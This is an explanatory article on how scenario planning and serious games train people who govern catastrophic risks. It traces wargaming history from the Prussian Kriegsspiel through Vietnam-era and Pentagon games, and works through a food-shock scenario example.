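# Scenario planning and serious games for training staff who govern long-term catastrophic risks

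## What are scenario planning and serious games, and why train risk staff with them?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast well. A group writes several contrasting accounts of what might happen and tests its present choices against each, looking for options that would work acceptably in most of them. A serious game has rules, roles and consequences, and people play it to learn or investigate something rather than for entertainment. Armed forces, hospitals, ministries and companies use both, along with related methods such as tabletop exercises and emergency drills, and the word "exercise" covers all of these.

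One group of users works on catastrophic risks, which are possible events with little or no precedent that could kill or severely harm a large share of humanity or a whole society. The usual examples are pandemics far worse than Covid-19, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and failures of advanced AI. The staff include civil servants who keep a national risk register (a government's list of the emergencies it should prepare for), analysts in foresight units (which study long-range futures for decision-makers), regulators, officials of international bodies, and policy staff at AI companies and foundations. Their expertise is unusual to train because few of them will see the event they prepare for.

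### The learning problem

A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained on roughly 30 per cent of those days. Psychologists call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported on American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that the forecasters could do this reliably.

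An official responsible for a hazard with a 1 per cent chance of striking in any year has about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it strike in a thirty-year career (0.99^30). If the annual chance were 0.1 per cent, that figure would be about 97 per cent. A quiet career is likely in both cases, so thirty uneventful years give the official very little help in telling a hazard from one a tenth as likely.

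The psychologist Robin Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, distinguished kind learning environments, such as weather forecasting, where people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Misleading feedback can make people surer of a mistaken belief. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York with a reputation for detecting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Preparedness work has the reverse difficulty, because a successful measure prevents the disaster it was meant for, and staff then see the same result as if the measure had been pointless.

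Hogarth and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. In their example, a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, so he never finds out how the others would have performed. Similarly, people who manage catastrophic risks lack experience of the catastrophe.

Long service does not fix this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009), one known for documenting the errors of intuition and the other its successes, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Before trusting an expert's intuition, they would ask whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. Drawing on more than a decade of real and virtual experience, they usually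 thought of a single course of action, ran through it in their heads and acted on it. By contrast, statistics from the training school showed that Kahneman's own early assessments of officer candidates for the Israeli army had negligible validity, and the feeling of knowing each candidate persisted even after the results were known. Staff who govern catastrophic risks are in a worse position than the assessors were, since they receive no comparable statistics on their own judgments.

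People who learn about a rare danger from experience also tend to give it less weight than people who are told the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between gambles. Half of them read the odds. The other half had to discover the odds by clicking on two buttons, each of which drew from a hidden set of payoffs, as many times as they liked before choosing. One problem offered a choice between a certain 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Of the students who read the odds, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who sampled. Small samples explain much of the difference, as 18 of the 25 students who sampled for this problem never saw the 32.

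In that experiment, "rare" events had probabilities of up to one in five and the stakes were small sums of money, so the size of the effect does not carry over to pandemics. The mechanism probably does, because the rarer an event is, the more likely a small sample is to miss it. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that it may lead parents who have read about a vaccine's side effects to disagree with doctors who have given the vaccine many times and seen almost none. An analyst who has just finished a risk assessment and a director who has seen no disaster in twenty-five years could disagree for the same reason.

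Exercises are meant to supply the missing experience. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. They cite experiments in which people watched the outcomes of a simulated process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Those experimenters knew the true probabilities and could build them in. Nobody knows the true course of an AI emergency, so the designer of an exercise has to make one up, and the players get prompt, vivid feedback from an invented world. If the invention is wrong in ways that matter, the exercise is itself a wicked environment. This is least worrying for things that recur in most crises, such as finding out who has the authority to close a border, and most worrying when players come away with a view of how likely the catastrophe is or how fast it would move.

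### How policymakers see the problem

Interviews with people involved in policymaking suggest that lack of experience is not the only obstacle. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission; others came from civil society groups and the private sector. All had roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophic threats. The researchers began with trusted contacts, who led them to other interviewees. This gave them access to some very senior people but not a representative sample, and they do not claim that their findings generalise to all policymaking.

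They sorted the interviewees' remarks into four themes. The first was scepticism. Interviewees across institutions and technologies thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected reform only after a disaster. One government adviser feared in late 2019 that the world would treat pandemics as the United States had treated homeland security before the September 11 attacks, and would see the need to act only once it was too late. The second theme, realism, covered power and incentives. Interviewees said that states look after their own citizens first, agencies compete for budgets, and lawmakers have little time for anything beyond the next problem. The third theme, influence, was more hopeful. Interviewees believed that a well-placed official could do real good, often by finding the right words. One described helping a congressional staffer change a small piece of wording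 in a directive, which moved a significant sum into ethics research. The fourth theme, governance outside government, covered hopes for codes of conduct, standards, funders and better incentives for scientists.

When asked about future threats, several interviewees turned quickly to problems they could soon fix by extending current practice, a habit that Nathan and Hyams call the problem-solving mindset. This habit presumably serves officials well most of the time, but it cuts short the thinking that an unprecedented event demands. A training exercise that keeps players working through such an event for several hours might counteract it. Vocabulary is another obstacle. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with concepts they already use.

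The study's summary of obstacles is more awkward for trainers. It lists short-term incentives, the neglect of the topic within institutions, and economic and strategic competition, but records no new obstacles under individual and interpersonal factors. Training works on individuals, so if these interviewees are right, even very good training will leave most of what holds governments back unchanged unless it also changes what an organisation rewards or puts on its agenda.

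### What participants do in each kind of exercise

Nieuwborg and Wolbers (2026), in *Gaming a Crisis*, mapped 472 articles and conference papers on games and crises and found that authors often use "serious game", "tabletop" and "wargame" interchangeably. Healthcare papers in particular seldom explain what their tabletops involved, so readers cannot tell whether the players chose their own moves or followed a script. It is safer to define each form by what the participants do.

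In a scenario workshop, staff compare possible futures. A health ministry might write one account of 2045 in which most antibiotics have failed and another in which cheap DNA synthesis has reached school laboratories, then check which items in its current budget would still make sense in both.

In a tabletop exercise, players sit together and talk through an unfolding crisis in role while a facilitator gives them new information, called injects. Nieuwborg and Wolbers mention one, published in 2005, in which 49 public health workers and partners in Arkansas dealt with a simulated outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome. The players' decisions need not have consequences in this format, because the facilitator can deliver the next inject whatever they decide.

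In a matrix game, players argue over what their actions would achieve, and the strength of the arguments affects the outcome. *Serious games for serious crises* (Smith, Sears and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, developed with the Department of National Defence and academic partners and ran in March 2019. Eighteen players formed six teams: three fictional states, a global health organisation, a medical charity and a wealthy private foundation. Over four rounds they prepared for a health crisis and then responded to an influenza outbreak. On its turn, each team proposed an action, said what it should achieve and explained why it would work. A team might deploy the military to contain the virus, arguing that the military has the resources, and another might object that frightened people would hide their infections. The facilitator weighed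 the arguments, judged how likely the action was to succeed and rolled dice. In this kind of game, a likely action might need a total of four or more on two dice, about a 92 per cent chance, and an unlikely one nine or more, about 28 per cent. In the 2019 game, the players put their early effort into a vaccine. By the time they had it, in the third round, the outbreak had spread exponentially and poor communication had left vulnerable groups reluctant to take the vaccine.

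A wargame sets human opponents against each other in a conflict, and each side's decisions shape what the other faces next. Nieuwborg and Wolbers summarise a 2022 study in which Lin-Greenberg used wargames to compare how players responded to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. Players were less likely to retaliate forcefully over the drone.

In a full-scale drill, people do the work instead of describing it, moving patients and equipment in something like real time. Klima and colleagues studied a drill across 16 hospitals in 2012 and, according to Nieuwborg and Wolbers, argued that such drills expose failures of communication and resource allocation that tabletop exercises tend to hide. Drills need a procedure to rehearse, so they are less useful for events that nobody has a procedure for.

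### What an exercise is for

An organiser may run an exercise to train people, test a plan, discover problems or persuade an audience. These purposes are easy to confuse, but they call for different design choices, from who plays to how the exercise ends.

Training exercises are meant to improve the players, so mistakes during play are welcome if the players do better afterwards. When an exercise is used to test a plan or an organisation, the organisers need to define success before they start, and mistakes count as evidence. For example, Nieuwborg and Wolbers report that Djalali and colleagues ran tabletop exercises in 23 Iranian hospitals and found substantial deficiencies in planning, decision-making and the use of command structures. Players who know that their hospital's score depends on how they play have good reason to be cautious, which is bad for learning.

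A game designed for discovery has no standard to meet. The organisers hope players will find a gap nobody had written down, but a single play can only suggest that the gap exists, because another group might have played differently. A game designed to persuade starts from a message. If organisers want a minister to feel how bad a pandemic could be, they may script the pandemic to get worse whatever the minister does. This can be reasonable, but the exercise is then not evidence that the country's plan would fail.

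The organisers of the Canadian game wanted to try out the method, encourage critical thinking about preparedness, and promote gender-based analysis, a Canadian government framework for assessing how a policy affects different groups of women, men and gender-diverse people. The last aim was at least partly persuasion, even though the audience was the eighteen players themselves.

### Four kinds of claim about results

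People who say an exercise worked may mean that participants valued it, changed their minds, or made better judgments afterwards, or that an institution acted differently. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Smith and colleagues emailed the Canadian players a survey three days after the game and got 14 replies. Most respondents agreed that such games are useful for foreign policy planning, which shows that they valued the experience. Most also said that they knew more about preparedness, though almost a third disagreed. This is weak evidence that the game changed minds, because the players had volunteered, they were rating their own learning, and there was no survey from before the game for comparison. Only seven of the 24 actions that teams proposed had any gender-based element, although the materials included a prompt for one in every round. Yet most players agreed that the game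 had promoted critical reflection on the subject. Smith and colleagues see value in this gap because it gave players something to examine in the debrief, the structured discussion after play. They may be right, but players who have a good discussion about neglecting gender may still go on neglecting it.

A game can change players' beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. A player who leaves an AI exercise thinking a disaster is ten times likelier may have been closer to the truth before playing. To show improvement, a researcher needs a standard, such as calibration on questions that will get answers. Few questions about catastrophic risks will, so researchers have to use substitutes and argue that the skill carries over. This matters because games may influence people a good deal. In a 2020 study that Nieuwborg and Wolbers include, Gordon and Yiannakoulias found that floods inside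 a game influenced players' decisions about flood protection more than exposure to real floods did.

Institutional change leaves traces, such as a budget line, a revised plan or a new rule about who decides, but these don't show that an exercise caused it. The institution may have been about to change anyway, and ruling this out requires a comparison or a close reconstruction of the decision. The change may also be a mistake, if the scenario that prompted it was misleading. Nieuwborg and Wolbers want researchers to replace ad hoc self-reports with validated measures, follow participants over time, and compare exercises with performance in real incidents. This last comparison is possible for floods and hospital emergencies, but most catastrophic risks have no real incident to use, so researchers have to work from what institutions do in the absence of one.

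## How did armed forces come to train with games, and did the games change decisions?

### The Prussian Kriegsspiel

Armies took up serious games because an officer can serve through decades of peace without ever commanding in battle. In 1812 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian civil servant, gave the king a war game, or Kriegsspiel, played on a model landscape on a large table. His son Georg, an artillery officer, made it practical to play in barracks. Schuurman, who has traced the history of war games, lists the son's use of a topographical map among the fundamental changes of 1824. Two teams sent orders to umpires, who moved the pieces, rolled dice to settle combat and told each team only what its own troops could have seen. The rules drew on data from test firings, and later designers followed this precedent with mixed success, according to *Kriegsspieler of the Month* (2022), a series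 from the Conflict Simulation Group at the University of Würzburg.

In Berlin, the younger Reisswitz ran games for a small circle of young officers and improved the rules. Prince Wilhelm heard about the games in 1824 and arranged a demonstration, where Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff, exclaimed that this was no game but "a school for war" (Heinemann, 2024). Within weeks Müffling had persuaded the king to order every regiment to acquire a set. The Conflict Simulation Group's profile of Müffling stresses how lucky this was, because he was interested in topography and officer education and was probably the most receptive man in the army.

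Adopting the Kriegsspiel changed how the Prussian army trained its officers, but it is much harder to establish whether officers who played the game fought better. Some in the army opposed it in the 1820s and 1830s, until Helmuth von Moltke, the later chief of staff, supported it. By the war of 1866 many Prussian officers, perhaps most, had some experience of the game, and after the victories of 1866 and 1870 other European armies copied it along with other parts of the Prussian system (Conflict Simulation Group, 2019). They copied it because Prussia had won, but Prussia also had railways, a strong general staff and, in 1866, a faster-firing rifle than Austria's, and nobody could separate the game's contribution from theirs. Henning (2021) notes in *Game on!* that historians have done very little systematic research on the Kriegsspiel.

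Many players learned to exploit the game's rules to win and lost sight of the military problem, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History*. Designers still struggle with this weakness. In the 1870s some Prussian officers responded by dropping most of the tables and letting an experienced umpire decide what happened. This "free" adjudication is quicker and harder to exploit, but the result depends on what the umpire believes about war.

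### The US Naval War College between the world wars

The strongest case that games shaped a war comes from Newport, Rhode Island, where the US Navy educates its senior officers. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that games were the main method of teaching there between the world wars, and that each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on War Plan Orange, the plan for a war with Japan. The navy gave each country a colour in its plans, and Japan's was orange. The usual count is 318 games between 1919 and 1941, and Vlahos lists the games in an appendix to *The Blue Sword* (1980).

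Early versions of the plan sent the battle fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, which officers nicknamed the "through ticket to Manila". When students and staff played this out in a 1933 game, the big ships reached Manila with damage below the waterline and no dockyard that could repair it. By the mid-1930s the planners had turned to a slower advance through the Marshall and Caroline Islands, seizing bases on the way, which is roughly how the navy later fought. The plan was still open to revision, and the game gave the planners a specific reason to change it.

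That was not the planners' only reason. Some had distrusted the dash for years, and the navy combined games with staff analysis and exercises at sea, as CIMSEC, a forum for naval affairs, points out. The games probably influenced decisions less through any single result than through the people who played them, since the planners were largely officers who had played a few years earlier. Officers kept returning to the college for new assignments and stayed close to its faculty, according to a second Hoover Institution essay, and many of them first thought about what aircraft or submarines would do to a fleet while playing the games.

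Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, had attended the college in 1922–23. In a 1960 address there, he said that nothing in the Pacific war had been a surprise "except the kamikaze tactics", the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots. Advocates of wargaming have quoted the remark ever since, but it is poor evidence of foresight. Sea History (2020) observes that Nimitz was playing to his audience. His remark is also hard to reconcile with events, since the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the navy, as did the range of Japan's best torpedoes and the failure of many American ones to explode. When hundreds of games cover the same war, almost anything that happens will resemble something in one of them. To test the claim, a historian would need to know what the players thought likely beforehand, including things that never happened.

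Nimitz had made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor. According to another essay from the Hoover Institution, he told that year's graduates that the college "strengthened and regularized" reasoning, so that officers working apart could reach decisions that supported a common plan. The history better supports this earlier claim, which was about training and was made before anyone knew how the war would go.

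### The Japanese games before Midway

Japan's navy had a strong gaming tradition too. German officers had introduced the practice to Japan in the late nineteenth century, and Japanese naval leaders credited games with helping them beat Russia in 1904–05. But between the world wars, Japanese naval officers increasingly used a game's result as evidence that a plan would succeed, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*.

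In May 1942 the Combined Fleet's staff gamed their coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll, with the chief of staff, Ugaki Matome, presiding. In the best-known story, an umpire rolled dice for an attack by Midway's bombers on the Japanese carriers and scored nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), Ugaki overruled him because he thought the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves if they were. He cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi, and the Kaga reappeared for the next stage of the campaign. American dive-bombers sank both ships in the actual battle a month later.

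Historians have reason to be careful with this account, which comes largely from a memoir by the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake. Okumiya was, by that account, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. American historians built their picture of the Japanese side at Midway on very few sources, and in *Shattered Sword* (2005) Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed that much of it was wrong, according to a review in HistoryNet. The errors included Fuchida's claim that the carriers were minutes from launching a strike when the Americans hit them, which readers had accepted for decades (Wargame Space, 2014).

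Ugaki's ruling was also more defensible than it appears in the story. In the battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without scoring a hit, and the dive-bombers that sank them came from American carriers. *H-006-1*, an overview by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a more damning version, in which the officer playing the American side did just what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it "impossible". The two versions differ on which attack the presiding officers rejected. If the second is right, they rejected the ambush that later sank their carriers.

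The games did change a decision. Afterwards Nagumo Chuichi, who commanded the carriers, received orders to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case an American fleet appeared. This was a sensible precaution, but Nagumo abandoned it under pressure on the morning of the battle. With no American carriers in sight, he told his crews to rearm those aircraft for a second strike on Midway. The games did not change the plan's underlying assumption that the American carriers would arrive late.

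### Political games at RAND

Nuclear weapons gave officials a new reason to use games. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, and politicians and diplomats would make the most important decisions. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, Herman Kahn was writing imagined accounts of how such a war might start. The social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran four games there in 1955 and 1956, and State Department officers joined the last one.

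Each team played a government and could do only what that government had the power to do. The game had no scoring table. RAND colleagues had tried a design that reduced the Cold War to numerical indices, and Goldhamer and Speier thought it lost too much of the politics. Players in the new game explained their moves in writing, referees could reject a move as implausible, and a player called "Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as the death of a leader or a failed harvest.

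In a 1959 article in *World Politics*, Goldhamer and Speier said the games were valuable for teaching, because players felt the pressure and uncertainty of decisions they had previously only written about, and found out what they did not know. They did not think a game could forecast events or prove a strategy, since each play follows only one of many possible paths. The games took a great deal of senior staff time, and no known policy decision followed from them. The method still spread, first to universities and then to the Pentagon. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of its champions, argued in 1964 with a sceptical RAND colleague, Robert Levine, over whether such games could teach anyone about real crises.

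### The Sigma games and Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran Sigma, a series of political and military games on Vietnam that is the standard example of a warning that nobody used. Sigma I-64 took place from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players and free adjudication, according to the archive's description of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Planners were considering air strikes on North Vietnam to save the failing government in the South, and the game tested whether the strikes would work.

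Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was there, later described the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, a classified article that the agency released in 2014. In his account, the players were mostly lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and the Blue team, which played the United States, included firm believers in air power. Blue bombed heavily, but North Vietnam endured the bombing and kept up its pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either expand the war, which might bring in China, or back down and lose prestige. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously charged that someone had rigged the game. A second game in September, with senior officials as players, ended much the same way.

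According to an account of a 2024 event at the Hoover Institution (2024), the series anticipated the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang, a need for as many as 500,000 troops, and mass protest at home. Some of this is less remarkable than it sounds, because the Blue players came from the organisations drafting the real plans and were partly forecasting their own behaviour. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, warned the same audience against judging a game by whether it predicted the future.

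The effect on policy was slight. Ford concluded that Sigma I's influence on planning was "apparently none". Two CIA officers who had played wrote to the agency's director that month, warning of "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve, but as far as Ford knew they got no reaction. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the results went past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson.

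Some officials did take notice. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was considering air strikes after a game had shown that they would not work. In October 1964 he sent the secretaries of state and defence and the national security adviser a long memorandum setting out four options, including a political settlement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ball recalled that two of the three dismissed it as a diversion from the question of how to win. John McCone, the CIA director, also lost confidence in the bombing plans, according to Schneider and Ganz. But by early 1965, according to Ford, McCone was arguing that if the United States bombed at all, it should do so suddenly and on a large scale. Someone who watched gradual bombing fail could conclude either that the country should stay out or that it should hit harder.

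Ball's word "demonstrated" was also too strong. The umpires decided how well North Vietnam would hold up, and the intelligence officers on the teams had reached their own view before play began. A month earlier, an interagency group had concluded in a report that bombing would not make Hanoi give in. The game illustrated this judgment vividly but did little to test it. LeMay's complaint therefore had some basis, even though the war proved him wrong.

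The response to that written report is also evidence against blaming the game. Ford judges that the report had no impact, and he lists other intelligence papers that were ignored too. Officials dismissed the forecast that bombing would probably fail, whatever form it came in. Ford argues that they cared less about Vietnam than about America's standing in the world, and had decided that a strong stand in Vietnam was necessary. The forecast left them with no option they were willing to take.

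### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the people responsible for the decisions took part in a game themselves. Jones (2026) reconstructs it in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College's War Room. Schelling proposed the game to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to take part in secret. Stand-ins spoke for both men, so the several hundred other participants did not know who was making the final decisions. Play began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks.

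The game started with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn and grew into a conventional invasion of West Germany. When the front began to break, Weinberger authorised a few low-yield nuclear shells. Under American doctrine, a limited strike of this kind was supposed to persuade Moscow to stop. The team playing the Soviet Union responded with similar weapons, both sides moved on to larger ones, and neither believed the other's explanations over the hotline. Weinberger, still following NATO doctrine, then ordered a general nuclear attack, bringing the simulated death toll to half a billion.

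Paul Bracken, a political scientist who chronicled the game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey then dropped several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack. Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, says it also exposed a serious misunderstanding of the Soviets. Both are informed witnesses, but they took part in the game, and the Pentagon has blacked out much of the after-action report, including its findings and their implications for real policy.

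The timing allows for the game to have had an effect, since Weinberger had signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced preparation for "protracted nuclear war", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* describes. But there were other reasons to move away from that policy. President Reagan was among the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War even before his first full briefing on the war plans in February 1982, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. In the autumn of 1983, a NATO exercise may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", in the words of a presidential advisory board whose report the National Security Archive obtained. Proud Prophet probably changed Weinberger's thinking. Showing that it changed American strategy would require planning documents from before and after the game that attribute the revisions to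 it, and the Pentagon has not released any.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. It involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue, the American side, could not intercept them, then struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. The umpires counted 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

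The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Red could do, for instance by making it switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. Van Riper stopped giving orders in protest, and his complaints reached the press. Officials replied that the live troops were available for only a few weeks and that stopping after the first day would have wasted their time. That is a fair reason to restart a training exercise, but the command had also presented the event as a test of new ways of fighting, and afterwards it declared those ideas broadly successful. The command acknowledged in its final report that the organisers had constrained Red until the ending was scripted. The unscripted opening was more informative, but it was only a single play under disputed simulation rules.

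### Where games reached decisions

The games that influenced plans, such as War Plan Orange and Proud Prophet, had players who would soon write those plans or already had the authority to change them. Sigma II also had senior players but lacked that influence, so rank alone was not enough. Timing seems to have mattered more. The Newport officers played years before the war, when it was still easy to change a route on paper. The Japanese staff played a month before Midway, with the operation already in motion, and by the autumn of 1964 Washington had tied its credibility to South Vietnam.

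Organisations were also more likely to act on a game's findings when they could do so without giving up their goal. American planners could still defeat Japan by the slower route, and Nagumo could hold back some aircraft and still attack. But for Johnson's advisers, taking the Sigma games seriously meant considering whether to give up their goal. Someone who runs an exercise for a ministry can likewise expect a finding that calls for a new telephone list to be better received than one that calls for dropping a flagship policy.

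These patterns come from a few famous games, which people remember because a later war made them look right or wrong. The thousands of ordinary games would be a better guide, but no one kept track of what followed from them.

### What the Pentagon records

In 2015 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that the American military's ability to run wargames had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. His initiative created a $10 million annual fund and a central repository of games. About five years later, a wargaming practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that nobody yet knew whether the defence department's games were working.

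The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Defense Analysis* (2023) covered games meant to inform decisions, not those held mainly for teaching, and drew on more than 50 organisations. It found that games for decisions were common and that many were said to have been used. The Marine Corps cites wargames among the foundations of its ten-year reorganisation, and the Space Force credits a long-running series with influencing national space policy. But officials told the auditors that it is difficult to link any one game to a particular policy, because games should run in series and alongside other analysis. They also said that no single game should justify a major decision. Not relying on a single game is good practice, but it also makes a claim of influence very hard to refute.

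The records are too patchy to show whether the games changed decisions. Only organisations that receive money from the fund have to upload anything to the repository. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. The services keep their data in systems that do not regularly share it, and some results are never recorded. Officials also described pressure on the results. Staff may avoid embarrassing the senior people who commissioned a game, and contractors have a financial reason to please them. One command suspected an aerospace company of using a game to promote systems it was selling.

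The GAO made ten recommendations and the department agreed with all of them. Seven were still open in the GAO's latest update, including those on sharing data and keeping a common calendar of games. As of December 2025, the department had not reported any progress on these. The three closed recommendations concern education standards for wargaming staff in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force, and in 2026 the Naval War College added a two-week introductory course. The GAO did not recommend that officials who commission a game record their plans before it and their actions afterwards.

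## How does scenario planning work, and how do foresight units use it?

Scenario planning compares several paths through a crisis, whereas a game follows one. The usual method is called "intuitive logics" because the group discusses how one event would lead to another instead of calculating probabilities. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it the standard method and trace it to RAND's Herman Kahn and the oil company planner Pierre Wack.

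### The method, worked through once

A fictional agriculture ministry, in a country that imports 40 per cent of its grain, wants to prepare for a global food shock, which is a sudden loss of harvests in several major producing regions at once. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could cause one by dimming sunlight, and a new crop disease might also cause one. All the ministry's numbers are fictional too.

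The planners start from a focal decision, which keeps the exercise from becoming a general discussion of the future. This ministry can afford one of four equally expensive investments: a grain reserve, purchase contracts with exporting countries, factories that could switch to making food from wood or natural gas, or a system for rationing food and diverting animal feed to people.

Next the planners list the driving forces that could affect how well the investments work, such as population, diets, fertiliser supply, world grain stocks and the politics of exporting countries. They sort the list by how much each force matters to the decision and how uncertain it is. Population matters a lot but changes slowly enough to forecast, so it is the same in every scenario. For the two forces that are both important and hard to predict, they choose how long harvests stay low (one season or five years)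 and whether exporters keep selling.

Crossing the two gives four scenarios. The planners write each one up as a story with causes and dates, because a minister would find little to argue with in a label like "short loss, closed trade". In that story, a disease might ruin the wheat in two exporting countries, whose governments ban exports to avoid losing the next election. Other exporters copy them within weeks, although the world still has enough grain. In the scenario with a long loss and open trade, the planners need to explain why an exporter would keep selling through five years of shortage. If they cannot, they should rewrite the scenario or drop it.

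The ministry's specialists then estimate how much of the national food shortfall each investment would cover, and the minister decides that anything under 50 per cent is unacceptable.

| Investment | Short loss, open trade | Short loss, closed trade | Long loss, open trade | Long loss, closed trade | Average | Acceptable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain reserve | 100% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 2 of 4 |
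| Purchase contracts | 80% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 40% | 2 of 4 |
| Convertible factories | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 35% | 2 of 4 |
| Rationing and feed diversion | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 54% | 4 of 4 |

Rationing is the robust option, though it isn't the best choice in any of the four scenarios. The grain reserve has a higher average, so a ministry that cared only about averages might well prefer it. If open and closed trade are equally likely, the reserve covers an average of 95 per cent of the shortfall in a short loss and 25 per cent in a long one, while rationing covers 57.5 and 50 per cent. A long loss would have to be more than 60 per cent likely for rationing to have the higher average. Choosing rationing means giving up some expected benefit to avoid a disaster in the worst cases, which is reasonable if deaths rise steeply as a shortage deepens.

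The result also depends on the minimum the minister chose. If it had been 55 per cent, rationing would have passed in only two scenarios, the same number as every other option. The specialists' estimates are guesses too, so the planners should vary them and check whether the result changes.

The last step is to choose early-warning signs that one scenario is becoming more likely than the others. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, compare watching these signs to measuring rainfall high on a mountain to predict a flood in the valley. The ministry might watch for export bans, falling grain stocks and volcanic sulphur in the upper atmosphere. It could also build one pilot factory and agree now to convert other factories if two large exporters stop selling. This small payment keeps a choice open until the ministry knows more.

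Schoemaker and Phadnis describe how the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, ran such a watch. Each quarter, 15 experts helped cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant, which they debated with managers. The agency noticed early that companies were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and it adjusted its logistics plans. Sometimes the most useful signal is one that fits none of the scenarios, because it suggests that the planners left something out.

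The same article describes how a chemical producer, Alchemy, tested its supply chain strategy for Asia against four scenarios around 2011 and gave priority to initiatives that could succeed in several. By mid-2014 the initiatives that suited most scenarios had advanced smoothly, and managers were suspending those that suited only one. The company therefore followed through on the exercise, though the case doesn't show that the suspended initiatives would have failed.

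### From Kahn to Shell

In *Learning from the Future* (2020), a Harvard Business School doctoral dissertation, J. Peter Scoblic describes the imagined wars that Kahn wrote at RAND as "ersatz experience", because strategists could invent several cases and reason from those if history offered no comparable one. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) follows the technique from American thermonuclear defence projects into company planning from the late 1960s onward.

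Wack worked in the London planning group of Royal Dutch Shell. By his own account, his team warned managers in 1972 that oil-exporting governments were earning more than they could usefully spend and would soon have good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team told them that oil would stay cheap and plentiful only if three miracles happened at once. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and the price soared. Business schools have since taught a version of the story in which Shell's managers had already thought the crisis through, held back on refineries and tankers sooner than their rivals, and lifted a weak company to near the top of the industry.

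Schoemaker and Phadnis, who say they know the case first-hand, give a different account. They write that one of Shell's first scenarios, from around 1970, anticipated the price rise, but the company ignored the set because a small group of central planners had written it without involving enough senior leaders. Later scenarios, which those leaders treated as their own, had far more effect, though they were perhaps less farsighted. Shell also had to train its managers and redesign its planning system before the method took hold.

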